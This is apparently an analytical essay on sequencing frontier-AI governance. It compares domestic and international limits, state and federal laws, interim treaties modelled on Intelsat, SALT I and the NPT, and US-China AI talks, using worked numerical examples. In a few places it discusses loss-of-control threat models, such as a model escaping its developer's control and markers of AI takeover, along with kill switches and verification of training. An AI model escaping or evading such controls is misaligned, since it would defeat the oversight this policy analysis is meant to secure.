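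Restriction should come first when the warning will be too short to act on. In Gan's full-speed takeoff, the labs cover the second half of the capability range in about three months. If the signs appeared only at the halfway point, those three months would not be enough even for the standby law, which needs five. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if dangerous systems are imminent. They published their essay in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei believes AI progress has sped up sharply since then.

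A government that could choose only one order would also have to compare a rough limit now with a better one later. Suppose the rough limit reduces risk by 8 percentage points and the better one by 20. Waiting is then better only if the probability of losing the opportunity to impose the better limit is below 60 percent. If the rough limit also has large economic costs, waiting is worthwhile even when that probability is somewhat higher.

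In practice the two can overlap. A pause that sends all compute to customers needs few skilled officials, whereas a cap on assessed risk needs many. Officials would learn from enforcing the pilots that the AI Futures Project recommends. A pilot that reserved 5 percent of compute for published safety research would slow companies very little and still give auditors real records to check.

Capacity is easy to lose. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned even this small requirement after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Restrictions, by contrast, tend to last longer than their makers expect, so a badly designed one may do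 harm for years. That is a good reason to build capacity first while the danger still looks distant, but it is a weak reason once the danger is close, because nobody can undo a catastrophe.

### Domestic rules before international ones

The United States can restrain its own companies without asking any other country. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a domestic rule today. A targeted international limit would require technology to check what the chips in another country's data centres are doing, and barely 50 people in the world work on it. Until that technology is ready, governments would have to rely on cruder methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

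The AI Futures Project puts the international agreement first in its AI 2040 scenario but suggests that, in reality, it may be better to start with a domestic rule. Officials could use what they learned from it to design an international one. China might also adopt similar rules, since it has its own reasons to want safe AI. If it did not, the United States could speed up again before it lost its lead. The group puts that lead at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped.

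Amodei's plan also starts with individual companies, with each frontier developer taking in embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, but he calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

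Many people reasonably fear that a country that slows down alone will lose ground, and this limits how long a domestic measure can last. Suppose a complete halt would use up the US lead in 12 months, and an agreement with China would take 18 months to negotiate and prepare for inspection. If both started on the same day, the lead would run out six months before the agreement began. To avoid that gap, the United States could open talks six months before the halt, or choose a milder limit that uses up half a month of lead for every month in force, so that the lead lasts 24 months. So even if the domestic rule takes effect first, diplomats and engineers need to start work on the international agreement before they see how the domestic rule works.

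Racing is also risky for the leading country. The AI Futures Project believes that US companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state, so China might steal a powerful model soon after they finish it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could even have a larger lead when the most capable systems arrived.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that meaningful international rules can come before advanced AI is in use. The United States sees little to gain from a treaty, governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its priorities as it learns more. Leicht points to the EU AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed once AI became a major political issue. A treaty negotiated over several years could run into the same trouble. On this view, countries agree only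 when events bring their interests together. Britain and the United States, for example, signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, after Britain could no longer afford a naval race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Leicht is persuasive about how slow diplomacy is, but governments can react to a disaster only if they survive it. The argument works best for harms that first appear on a small scale, such as cyberattacks. It is weaker for a sudden loss of control, where the first serious failure might leave no chance to respond. The politics have also changed somewhat since the essay appeared. The United States and China now have a bilateral dialogue on AI, which IFP wants them to use to draft risk guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

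Even if Leicht is right, there is work to do before a crisis. Leicht recommends having short, self-contained proposals ready for leaders to adopt when one comes. A domestic rule that inspectors had already tried would be a much better source for these proposals than an untested plan.

International rules should come first when a rival is only weeks behind or makes most of its progress independently, because a domestic limit would use up the lead before achieving much. They could also come first by accident, if a crisis brought leaders together before any legislature had acted.

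A government can lift a domestic limit in a day, but it can't restore its lead by decree. Its companies could recover some of the lost time through catch-up growth, though a rushed restart would be dangerous.

### State rules before federal ones

In the United States, the states have acted first. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws. All three are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York harmonised its law with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of rules.

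The state laws are modest. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state legislators returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. Winter and Bullock note that the laws largely turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into duties. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* puts SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. IFP points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

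Congress can override state laws through pre-emption. In 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) records that this attempt also failed, that Trump issued an executive order on the subject in December, and that the White House published a framework for a national standard in March 2026.

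Whether state laws make companies want a national law depends on how much the state laws differ. Suppose Alder spends $20 million a year to comply with one set of rules, and each further state with matching rules adds $1 million. Three matching laws would cost it $22 million a year, and three conflicting ones would cost $60 million. A single national law replacing them would cost it $20 million, and it would pay nothing if the state laws were pre-empted without a replacement.

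Alder can lobby for a national law, with a 50 percent chance of success, or for bare pre-emption, with a 10 percent chance. If the state laws conflict, a national law would save $40 million, so lobbying for it is worth $20 million on average, compared with $6 million for bare pre-emption. If the state laws match, a national law would save only $2 million, so lobbying for it is worth $1 million on average, less than the $2.2 million for bare pre-emption.

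Pahle and colleagues make the first half of this argument for climate policy, where a patchwork of state rules can hamper trade and push the national government to act. New York spared companies needless expense by matching California, but it probably also reduced the pressure for a national law. The Senate's vote increased that pressure. If Alder put the chance of bare pre-emption below about 4.5 percent, it would prefer a national law even when the state laws matched.

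Companies also worry about laws that states have not passed yet. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states test common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. It wants Congress to go further than the states on evaluations and to override state laws on the same frontier risks. That would protect OpenAI from a stricter state law later, a benefit that Alder's calculation leaves out.

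The draft Great American AI Act shows the promise and the danger of this route. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its frontier provisions closely track the three state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judges it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws. The draft's three-year suspension of state rules on model development would last twice as long as the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. If the federal rules proved too weak, the states might be unable to correct them in time.

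Pre-emption is the hardest of these steps to undo. Winter and Bullock infer from the passage of only 27 federal bills in 2023 that Congress would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state rules or to follow it with a substantial AI law. They recommend deciding on the federal approach to each problem first, then overriding only the state laws that conflict with it. The United States handled earlier technologies in this order.

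A federal law should come first if states are about to impose conflicting duties, or if the rules depend on confidential information. Winter and Bullock think most states lack the capacity to protect and use detailed reports on frontier models. Federal action is also better if the state laws would otherwise become a ceiling. Two federal bills already go further than the state laws on incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to state whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover some models that a company never releases.

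### Which measures need which others

The order matters most where one measure can't work without another. The chart below starts with the measures that need least preparation.

| Measure | What it needs first | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | A state or federal law | Moderate: legislators must repeal it |
| A larger CAISI | Money from Congress, and a law to make the agency permanent | Easy: one budget can cut it |
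| Embedded evaluators | The company's consent at first, then a legal right of access | Easy until the law guarantees access |
| A short domestic pause | Clear legal authority and a way to check that compute serves customers | Easy to lift, but the lost lead may not return |
| Minimum compute shares or a lag on models used for AI research | Evaluators who can see internal records, and reliable capability tests for adjusting the limit | Moderate: officials can adjust the numbers |
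| A standby law that restricts companies at a set threshold | Agreed thresholds, and an agency able to tell when a company has crossed them | Moderate: Congress must amend it |
| A cap on assessed risk | Guaranteed access, agreed methods of estimating risk, and practice with a simpler limit | Moderate: officials can change the cap, but a weak version may displace better rules |
| Pre-emption of state frontier laws | A federal law already in force that covers the same risks | Very hard: Congress rarely revisits such laws |
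| A targeted international limit | Domestic enforcement in each country, tested verification technology, and intelligence about undeclared data centres | Hard: a country that leaves may restart the race |

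## Making interim deals between rival states

A government can fine a company or take it to court for breaking a domestic limit, but no authority has that power over the United States and China. If one of them broke a deal, the other could respond only on its own, such as by imposing sanctions or leaving the deal. Before signing even a temporary agreement, each government therefore asks how strong its position will be if the talks on permanent terms fail.

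### What a freeze does to each side's fallback

Suppose two rival states consider freezing frontier training for a year while they negotiate a lasting agreement. The leader is eight months ahead, and a lasting agreement would be worth as much to it as a 12-month lead. During the freeze, the follower would gain three months on the leader through theft and through research that the deal doesn't cover. If the talks fail, the leader's advantage has shrunk to five months. With p as the chance that the talks succeed, the leader should accept the freeze only if

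12p + 5(1 − p) > 8

or when p is above 43 percent. If tighter inspection kept the follower's gain to one month, a 20 percent chance would be enough. Better inspection can therefore persuade a reluctant leader even if nobody becomes more hopeful about the talks.

The follower does the same calculation. Suppose a lasting agreement is worth as much to it as closing the gap by four months. Once it has gained three months from the freeze, it has little to lose if the talks collapse, so it can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. If it expected to gain five months, it would want the talks to fail and would negotiate only to keep the freeze going. The leader's threat to leave is strongest on the first day and weakens as its lead shrinks.

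Both states also have a reason to build up before the freeze starts, as Chinese companies did by ordering chips ahead of export controls.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have more reason to keep an agreement they expect to last, because they would lose years of cooperation by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms before they sign. An interim deal lowers the stakes of the first negotiation and so makes it faster, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for the final agreement.

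### Intelsat's promise to renegotiate

The countries that founded Intelsat in 1964 made this trade openly. The United States had a large technological lead, and COMSAT, the company it had created to run the system, had already ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. Forethought recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. If the talks had failed, the United States could have gone ahead without the Europeans.

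Under the interim terms, the US share of the votes started at 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever.

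In exchange, members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions. They also got an unusually specific promise to renegotiate. Intelsat's governing committee first had to report on the alternatives, which it did in December 1968. The United States then had to convene the talks, and the permanent agreements had to protect members' investments and give every party a part in setting policy.

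The conference opened in February 1969 and took more than two years to agree on a text, with help from a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The definitive agreements capped the US vote at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

The United States had expected to lose influence, and in 1969 it still needed the other members. A global system required ground stations in other countries, and the United States wanted developing countries to use an American-led network instead of a Soviet one.

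A state that developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) during the interim stage might no longer need its partners, so they could rely much less on its promise to renegotiate. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives them more leverage, but they would have to use it before AGI arrived. Intelsat was also a deal among friendly states. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system in 1971, which remained small. Intelsat is therefore a much better guide to what the United States could agree with Japan or Germany than with China.

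### What SALT I left free

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, to sign a permanent treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty) and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1 and capped launchers on submarines.

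The United States had 1,054 of the land-based launchers and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction. The Soviet force had grown from about 1,000 missiles to about 1,500 during the two and a half years of talks, and the freeze let Moscow keep all of them. Washington accepted the unequal numbers because it had no plans to build more launchers, so the freeze stopped only the Soviet programme. The United States also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and was ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

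The agreement set no limit on these multiple warheads. The United States did not want to give up its advantage, and satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. The Soviet Union then began to deploy multiple warheads on larger missiles that could carry more. By the end of the decade, the technology that the United States had chosen not to limit in 1972 threatened its own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully.

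To press for the next stage, the United States also threatened to exit, declaring during the talks that it might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits within five years. They did not agree in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, each government announced that it would keep observing it. In 1979 they signed a successor, SALT II, with equal ceilings and a limit on missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate never approved it, so it never legally took effect, but both countries broadly kept to its terms until 1986. The interim limits therefore lasted longer than planned, and the number of warheads kept growing. Without the freeze, the number of launchers might have grown as well.

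An AI freeze would be harder to check than the 1972 missile freeze. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Missiles took years to develop and test, whereas a developer can improve a model within weeks and a thief can copy it. A few hundred extra launchers changed little in 1972 because each superpower could have destroyed the other even after being attacked, but nobody can be sure that a few months' lead in AI would matter as little. Negotiators would still be tempted, as they were then, to leave out whatever the leader does best. If they limited only the size of training runs, a country with better algorithms would gain most until its rival learned the same methods.

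### The 1967 cut-off

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. China qualified because it had first tested a device a little over two years before that date. India first tested one in 1974, so it could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

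The cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to meet it. But the rule rewarded countries that had acted earlier, and governments that expect a similar rule for AI may decide to build early. If a treaty let each country keep the data centres and models it had on the day of signing, countries would have a reason to keep building during negotiations. Back-dating the cut-off would remove that incentive, but countries that were behind would then have to accept a permanent disadvantage and would want something in return.

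Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. They also got a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. In 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely, and the countries without weapons lost their best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals greatly since the Cold War, but none of the five recognised powers has given up its weapons. The disarmament promise was much weaker than the promise in the Intelsat agreements because it had no deadline.

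A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect, but no comparable event marks when a country acquires dangerous AI, and the country can make an old model more capable with new software. A cut-off would have to refer to something countable, such as chips, and countries would argue about what those chips could do.

### Three proposals for AI

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. An appendix describes six stages as one hypothetical path to it. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data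 centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to check how each other's chips are used. The agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages would cover preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely.

The two countries would gain the most from joining early. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that can amend the agreement only by consensus, so each would have a veto over later terms. Other countries that joined could gain security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Outsiders would face export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb outsiders' data centres.

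Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, though they think the lead is worth little on its own. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

If the path stopped after the second stage, both countries could still train whatever they liked, but each would know more about the other's data centres. That would reduce false alarms, though it could also help a country plan a theft or an attack. If the path stopped after the third stage, they would have tested inspection methods they could use in a later crisis.

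To limit cheating when the agreement starts, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-class chips on the first day and clusters of more than 1,000 within ten days. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so most operators could not finish a banned run before inspectors arrived.

The greatest threat to the agreement would be a country leaving after it took effect. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, move its AI chips out of its territory or disable them. This would remove any gain from leaving if the country complied, but a nuclear-armed country could refuse, and the others would have to either accept this or use force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One stronger option they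 suggest is to install switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Inspections of suspected secret sites have a similar weakness. They need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, although each would still have its own intelligence services.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would require less at the start. Members would accept audits of models trained above a compute threshold. An international network of government AI safety institutes would carry out the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. A country that doubts the danger can sign because it expects no pause. Early members would help decide how the institutes measure risk. Countries that stayed out would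 lose that influence, but little else unless members added trade penalties.

If the institutes never ordered a pause, the race would continue, although governments would have working auditors. That would be the right outcome if the danger never appeared, but not if the institutes had simply failed to agree, and the members would give them reasons to disagree. The leading country would reach the danger line first, and if it stopped there with an eight-month lead, its rival could catch up eight months later without breaking any rule. The leader would therefore want the line set as high as possible. Every member would also have a reason to stockpile chips before the line was near.

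Forethought has drafted a third design, based on Intelsat, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought calls the design a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

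The founders would gain a share of the profits and some control over the technology. The other countries could form a coalition first to make a bargain with the United States more likely. The coalition could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, close its markets to American AI or build a rival project. Forethought accepts that such threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near.

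Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought would encourage China to join and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But even to be in good standing, China would have to give up its own frontier models in exchange for promises from a project with an American majority.

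The treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. As Forethought defines it, AGI would arrive near the end of the takeoff, so the founders might not settle the permanent terms until years after the most dangerous period. If they never settled them, the United States would keep its majority over a far more powerful technology than in 1969. The proposal guards against this mainly with physical safeguards, which would do more than any deadline to secure a promise to renegotiate after AGI. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and no country would hold a complete copy of the weights, if engineers could make this work.

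### Export controls during negotiations

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could help a negotiation by slowing China down and giving Washington something to trade. Opponents reply that the restrictions push China to make its own chips, which would leave the United States with neither advantage. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators broadly agree that more restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

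Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks after meeting Chinese leaders in November 2026 support both sides. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, is still the most advanced that China can buy with a licence. Bessent said there had been few orders for it because China is trying to build its own chips, and that China is "probably many years behind". An offer to sell more H200s would therefore be a weak concession. But if Bessent is right about China's lag, export controls still provide time before China catches up.

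Whether chip export controls delay China for long enough depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the controls halve the computing power available to Chinese developers but also lead China to stop needing foreign chips in 2031 instead of 2034. If the critical period comes before 2031, the controls will have slowed China when it mattered. If it comes between 2031 and 2034, the United States will have lost its leverage by the time it needs it. People who expect a takeoff soon therefore have good reason to favour the controls, while those who expect decades of gradual progress have less reason to do so.

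A control also gives a government no bargaining power if the government refuses to bargain over it. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, reports that the US Trade Representative kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks. On November 16, three days before the two presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The meeting still went ahead, so chip controls don't rule out talks about accidents and military AI. It is much less clear that China would accept inspections or a limit on training while the controls remained.

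Self-sufficiency would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips through the supply chain, which is now concentrated in a few countries, and they want to keep it concentrated. If China made its own chips, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. The controls have also created a black market. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and nobody has an official record of where these chips are. One possible compromise is to keep the controls during the talks but offer to relax them in steps for chips in data centres that inspectors can visit. China would then gain from verification, and the United States could stop the sales if the talks failed.

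### Rivals that copy

The leading state gives up less in an interim deal if its rival's progress depends on copying, because slowing down also slows the rival. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too for this reason. Wang reports that on September 8 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. The accusation does not show how much of those companies' progress comes from distillation.

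Copying can bring a follower up to the leader's level but not past it. Suppose the follower is six months behind, advances as fast as the leader, and gets half its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower can still copy existing models and may catch up within six months. After that, it has nothing left to copy and advances at half speed. A year after the leader stopped, the follower is three months ahead, instead of the six it would be at full speed. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up implies that the follower would slow down before it caught up.

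The argument is therefore a better answer to the fear that China would race far ahead than to the fear that the United States would lose its lead. It also depends on how the slowdown works. If American companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, rivals could keep training their own models on the outputs. To slow them down, the companies would also have to block suspected copiers and protect their weights and research. If that worked, China would have less to gain by stalling and more reason to accept a joint limit.

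### Where US-China contacts stand

The United States and China have so far agreed only to steps that would leave neither worse off if the talks collapsed. A near-accident shows why even such steps could be useful. According to a CNN account relayed by Wang, a US military analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report contained the false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

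CNN published the story on September 18, and US and Chinese officials met in New York two days later, though neither government has linked the two events. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

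The U.S. and Chinese statements are almost identical apart from one word. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. More seriously, neither statement defines an incident. Wang says one of the main open questions is who decides what counts as a serious threat.

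The definition of a reportable incident matters because a country that reports one also reveals what its models can do and how its safeguards failed. Governments will be most willing to use the channel for accidents that the other side would notice anyway and might mistake for an attack, like the boarding of a ship. They will be less willing to report a model that escaped its developer's control inside their own borders, though that may be the more important warning. Agreeing in advance on a short list of reportable events would make it harder for governments to justify not reporting them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

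On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a useful step towards common tests. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. AsiaOne's report on the meeting's results doesn't mention the incident channel, so the channel may not be running yet.

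These contacts resemble parts of the first two stages in Scher and colleagues' appendix, but without the exchange of information about data centres or advance notice of training runs. The next steps would require the leader to give up more, and Washington is reluctant to take them. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with this view is unlikely to accept a freeze, but it could accept advance notice of the largest training runs, which would slow neither country.

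The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks before they produce a list of reportable incidents.

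## Comparing whole paths to the target regime

An interim measure affects what companies do before it starts and what legislators can pass after it ends, so a strict pause can turn out worse than a milder limit that starts sooner. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, warns that some proposals look great at first glance but fail once someone traces their effects through a scenario. A government can do that tracing in six steps:

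1. State the target regime and the disaster it should prevent. Even "AI takeover" needs a definition. The AI Futures Project lists late markers, such as more than a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive losing the power to switch off the company's own data centre. An early marker leaves time to act, but people may find it harder to agree on.
2. Describe the likely course without the measure, including the laws and voluntary steps that would come anyway. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, so it is worth comparing the paths for both an early and a late date.
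3. Predict how each company and state will respond before, during and after the measure. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a cap on monthly risk and a lag on the models used for AI research both make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe, but make a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when a racing rival can draw level at a high level of capability.
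4. Add up the risk and the cost separately. Gan reports what customers lose alongside the chance of catastrophe and doesn't convert one into the other, which lets readers apply their own weights.
5. Estimate how the path changes the chance of reaching the target regime, for example through ratcheting or crowding out.
6. Find the assumption that would reverse the ranking, and check it before anything else.

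### Three paths over 24 months

Suppose a government is choosing among three paths. Path A has no interim measure, and the hazard is 2 percent a month throughout. On Path B, the government announces a 12-month pause six months ahead. Companies rush before it starts, which raises the hazard to 3 percent. The hazard falls to 0.5 percent during the pause, then rises to 2.5 percent for six months because of catch-up growth. On Path C, a limit starts at once and holds the hazard at 0.5 percent for 18 months. A controlled exit then keeps it at 1 percent for the last six months.

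Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe remaining after the 24 months is 10 percent if the target regime is in place and 50 percent if it isn't. Suppose also that the chance of reaching the regime is 60 percent on Paths A and B but only 40 percent on Path C, perhaps because the sudden limit angers companies or because its success reduces the demand for a permanent law.

| | Path A: no measure | Path B: pause announced ahead | Path C: immediate limit, controlled exit |
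|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard over 24 months | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Risk over 24 months | 38% | 32% | 14% |
| Chance of reaching the target regime | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Later risk | 26% | 26% | 34% |
| Total risk | 54% | 50% | 43% |

If H is the cumulative hazard and q is the chance of reaching the regime, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is

e^(−H) × [0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)]

For Path C, this is 0.861 × (0.36 + 0.30) = 0.568, so the total risk is about 43 percent.

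Path B's pause reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.18, but the companies' responses cancel half of that reduction, because rushing adds 0.06 and catch-up growth adds 0.03. If the rush raised the hazard above 4.5 percent a month instead of 3, Path B would be worse than no measure.

### What would reverse the ranking

Path C is less likely to reach the target regime, but its chance would have to fall a long way to change the result. Path C stays ahead of Path B while that chance exceeds about 20 percent, and ahead of Path A while it exceeds about 8 percent. Path B would also be better if the government lost control of the restart when exiting Path C and the hazard rose above about 3.1 percent a month for the last six months.

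The ranking also depends on the risk of catastrophe without the regime, which is easier to overlook. If that risk were above 77 percent instead of 50, Path B would have the lowest total risk, and above 91 percent even Path A would have a lower total risk than Path C. Somebody who believes only the target regime can prevent a catastrophe should therefore care more about reaching it than about reducing risk in the meantime, while somebody who thinks the world could avoid a catastrophe without it has more reason to choose Path C.

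Gan tests several actual proposals in a similar way, under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares lower the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves research compute into safety work lowers it by between 21 and 68 points. The effect of a cap on monthly risk ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the effect of a lag on research models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. The risk cap can reduce the risk most, but a government that doesn't know which assumptions hold has a reason to begin with compute shares or the pause, which reduce it under all ten sets. The model doesn't include rivals, so these results leave out the international effects in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

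### What the total leaves out

The totals include only catastrophes. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, which means about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Path C would then have to delay the medical benefits by more than eight and a half years before the extra deaths outweighed its advantage over Path A, so an 18-month delay would not change the ranking. This calculation leaves out improvements in people's quality of life, which would strengthen the case for speed, and future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution.

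Concentration of power is harder to measure in the same units. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus, and that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Path C's 14 percent could be accurate even if the path's limit left one government agency with the only models still improving. An evaluator should therefore record separately who could still train frontier models on each path, who could stop them, and whether a court or legislature could overrule either.

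The burdens of delay also fall unequally. Bostrom argues that old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from faster progress, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. A total that treats everyone alike hides this conflict, as well as the position of people in countries that have no say in the measure but share the danger.

Errors can also be linked, which an evaluator who checks each estimate separately would miss. Suppose Path C's limit might fail completely, leaving the hazard at 2 percent a month. If the chance of reaching the target regime stayed at 40 percent after a failure, Path C would beat Path A as long as the chance of failure was below about 69 percent. But a failed limit would probably also discredit its supporters. If that cut the chance of reaching the regime to 20 percent, the threshold would fall to about 53 percent.

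### The value of keeping options open

In practice, the government can learn during the first stage and adjust the next, whereas each of the three paths is fixed at the start. Economists study choices that can be adjusted later as real options, which *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) describes as small investments that generate future flexibility. Winter and Bullock apply the same idea to government when they argue for building capacity first.

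Suppose a government could commit today to a ten-year limit on capability research. There is a 50 percent chance that the danger is high, in which case the limit brings a net benefit of $100 billion. If the danger is low, the limit costs $60 billion. Committing today is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = $20 billion on average, so it looks worthwhile.

But the government could first spend $10 billion on a one-year pilot that shows whether the danger is high, then adopt the limit only if it is needed. The year's delay would reduce the benefit to $85 billion. The pilot's expected value is 0.5 × 85 − 10 = $32.5 billion, so committing today is a mistake even though doing so also has a positive expected value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how companies adopt AI, states the general rule that a positive expected value is usually not enough to justify an irreversible investment with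 an uncertain payoff.

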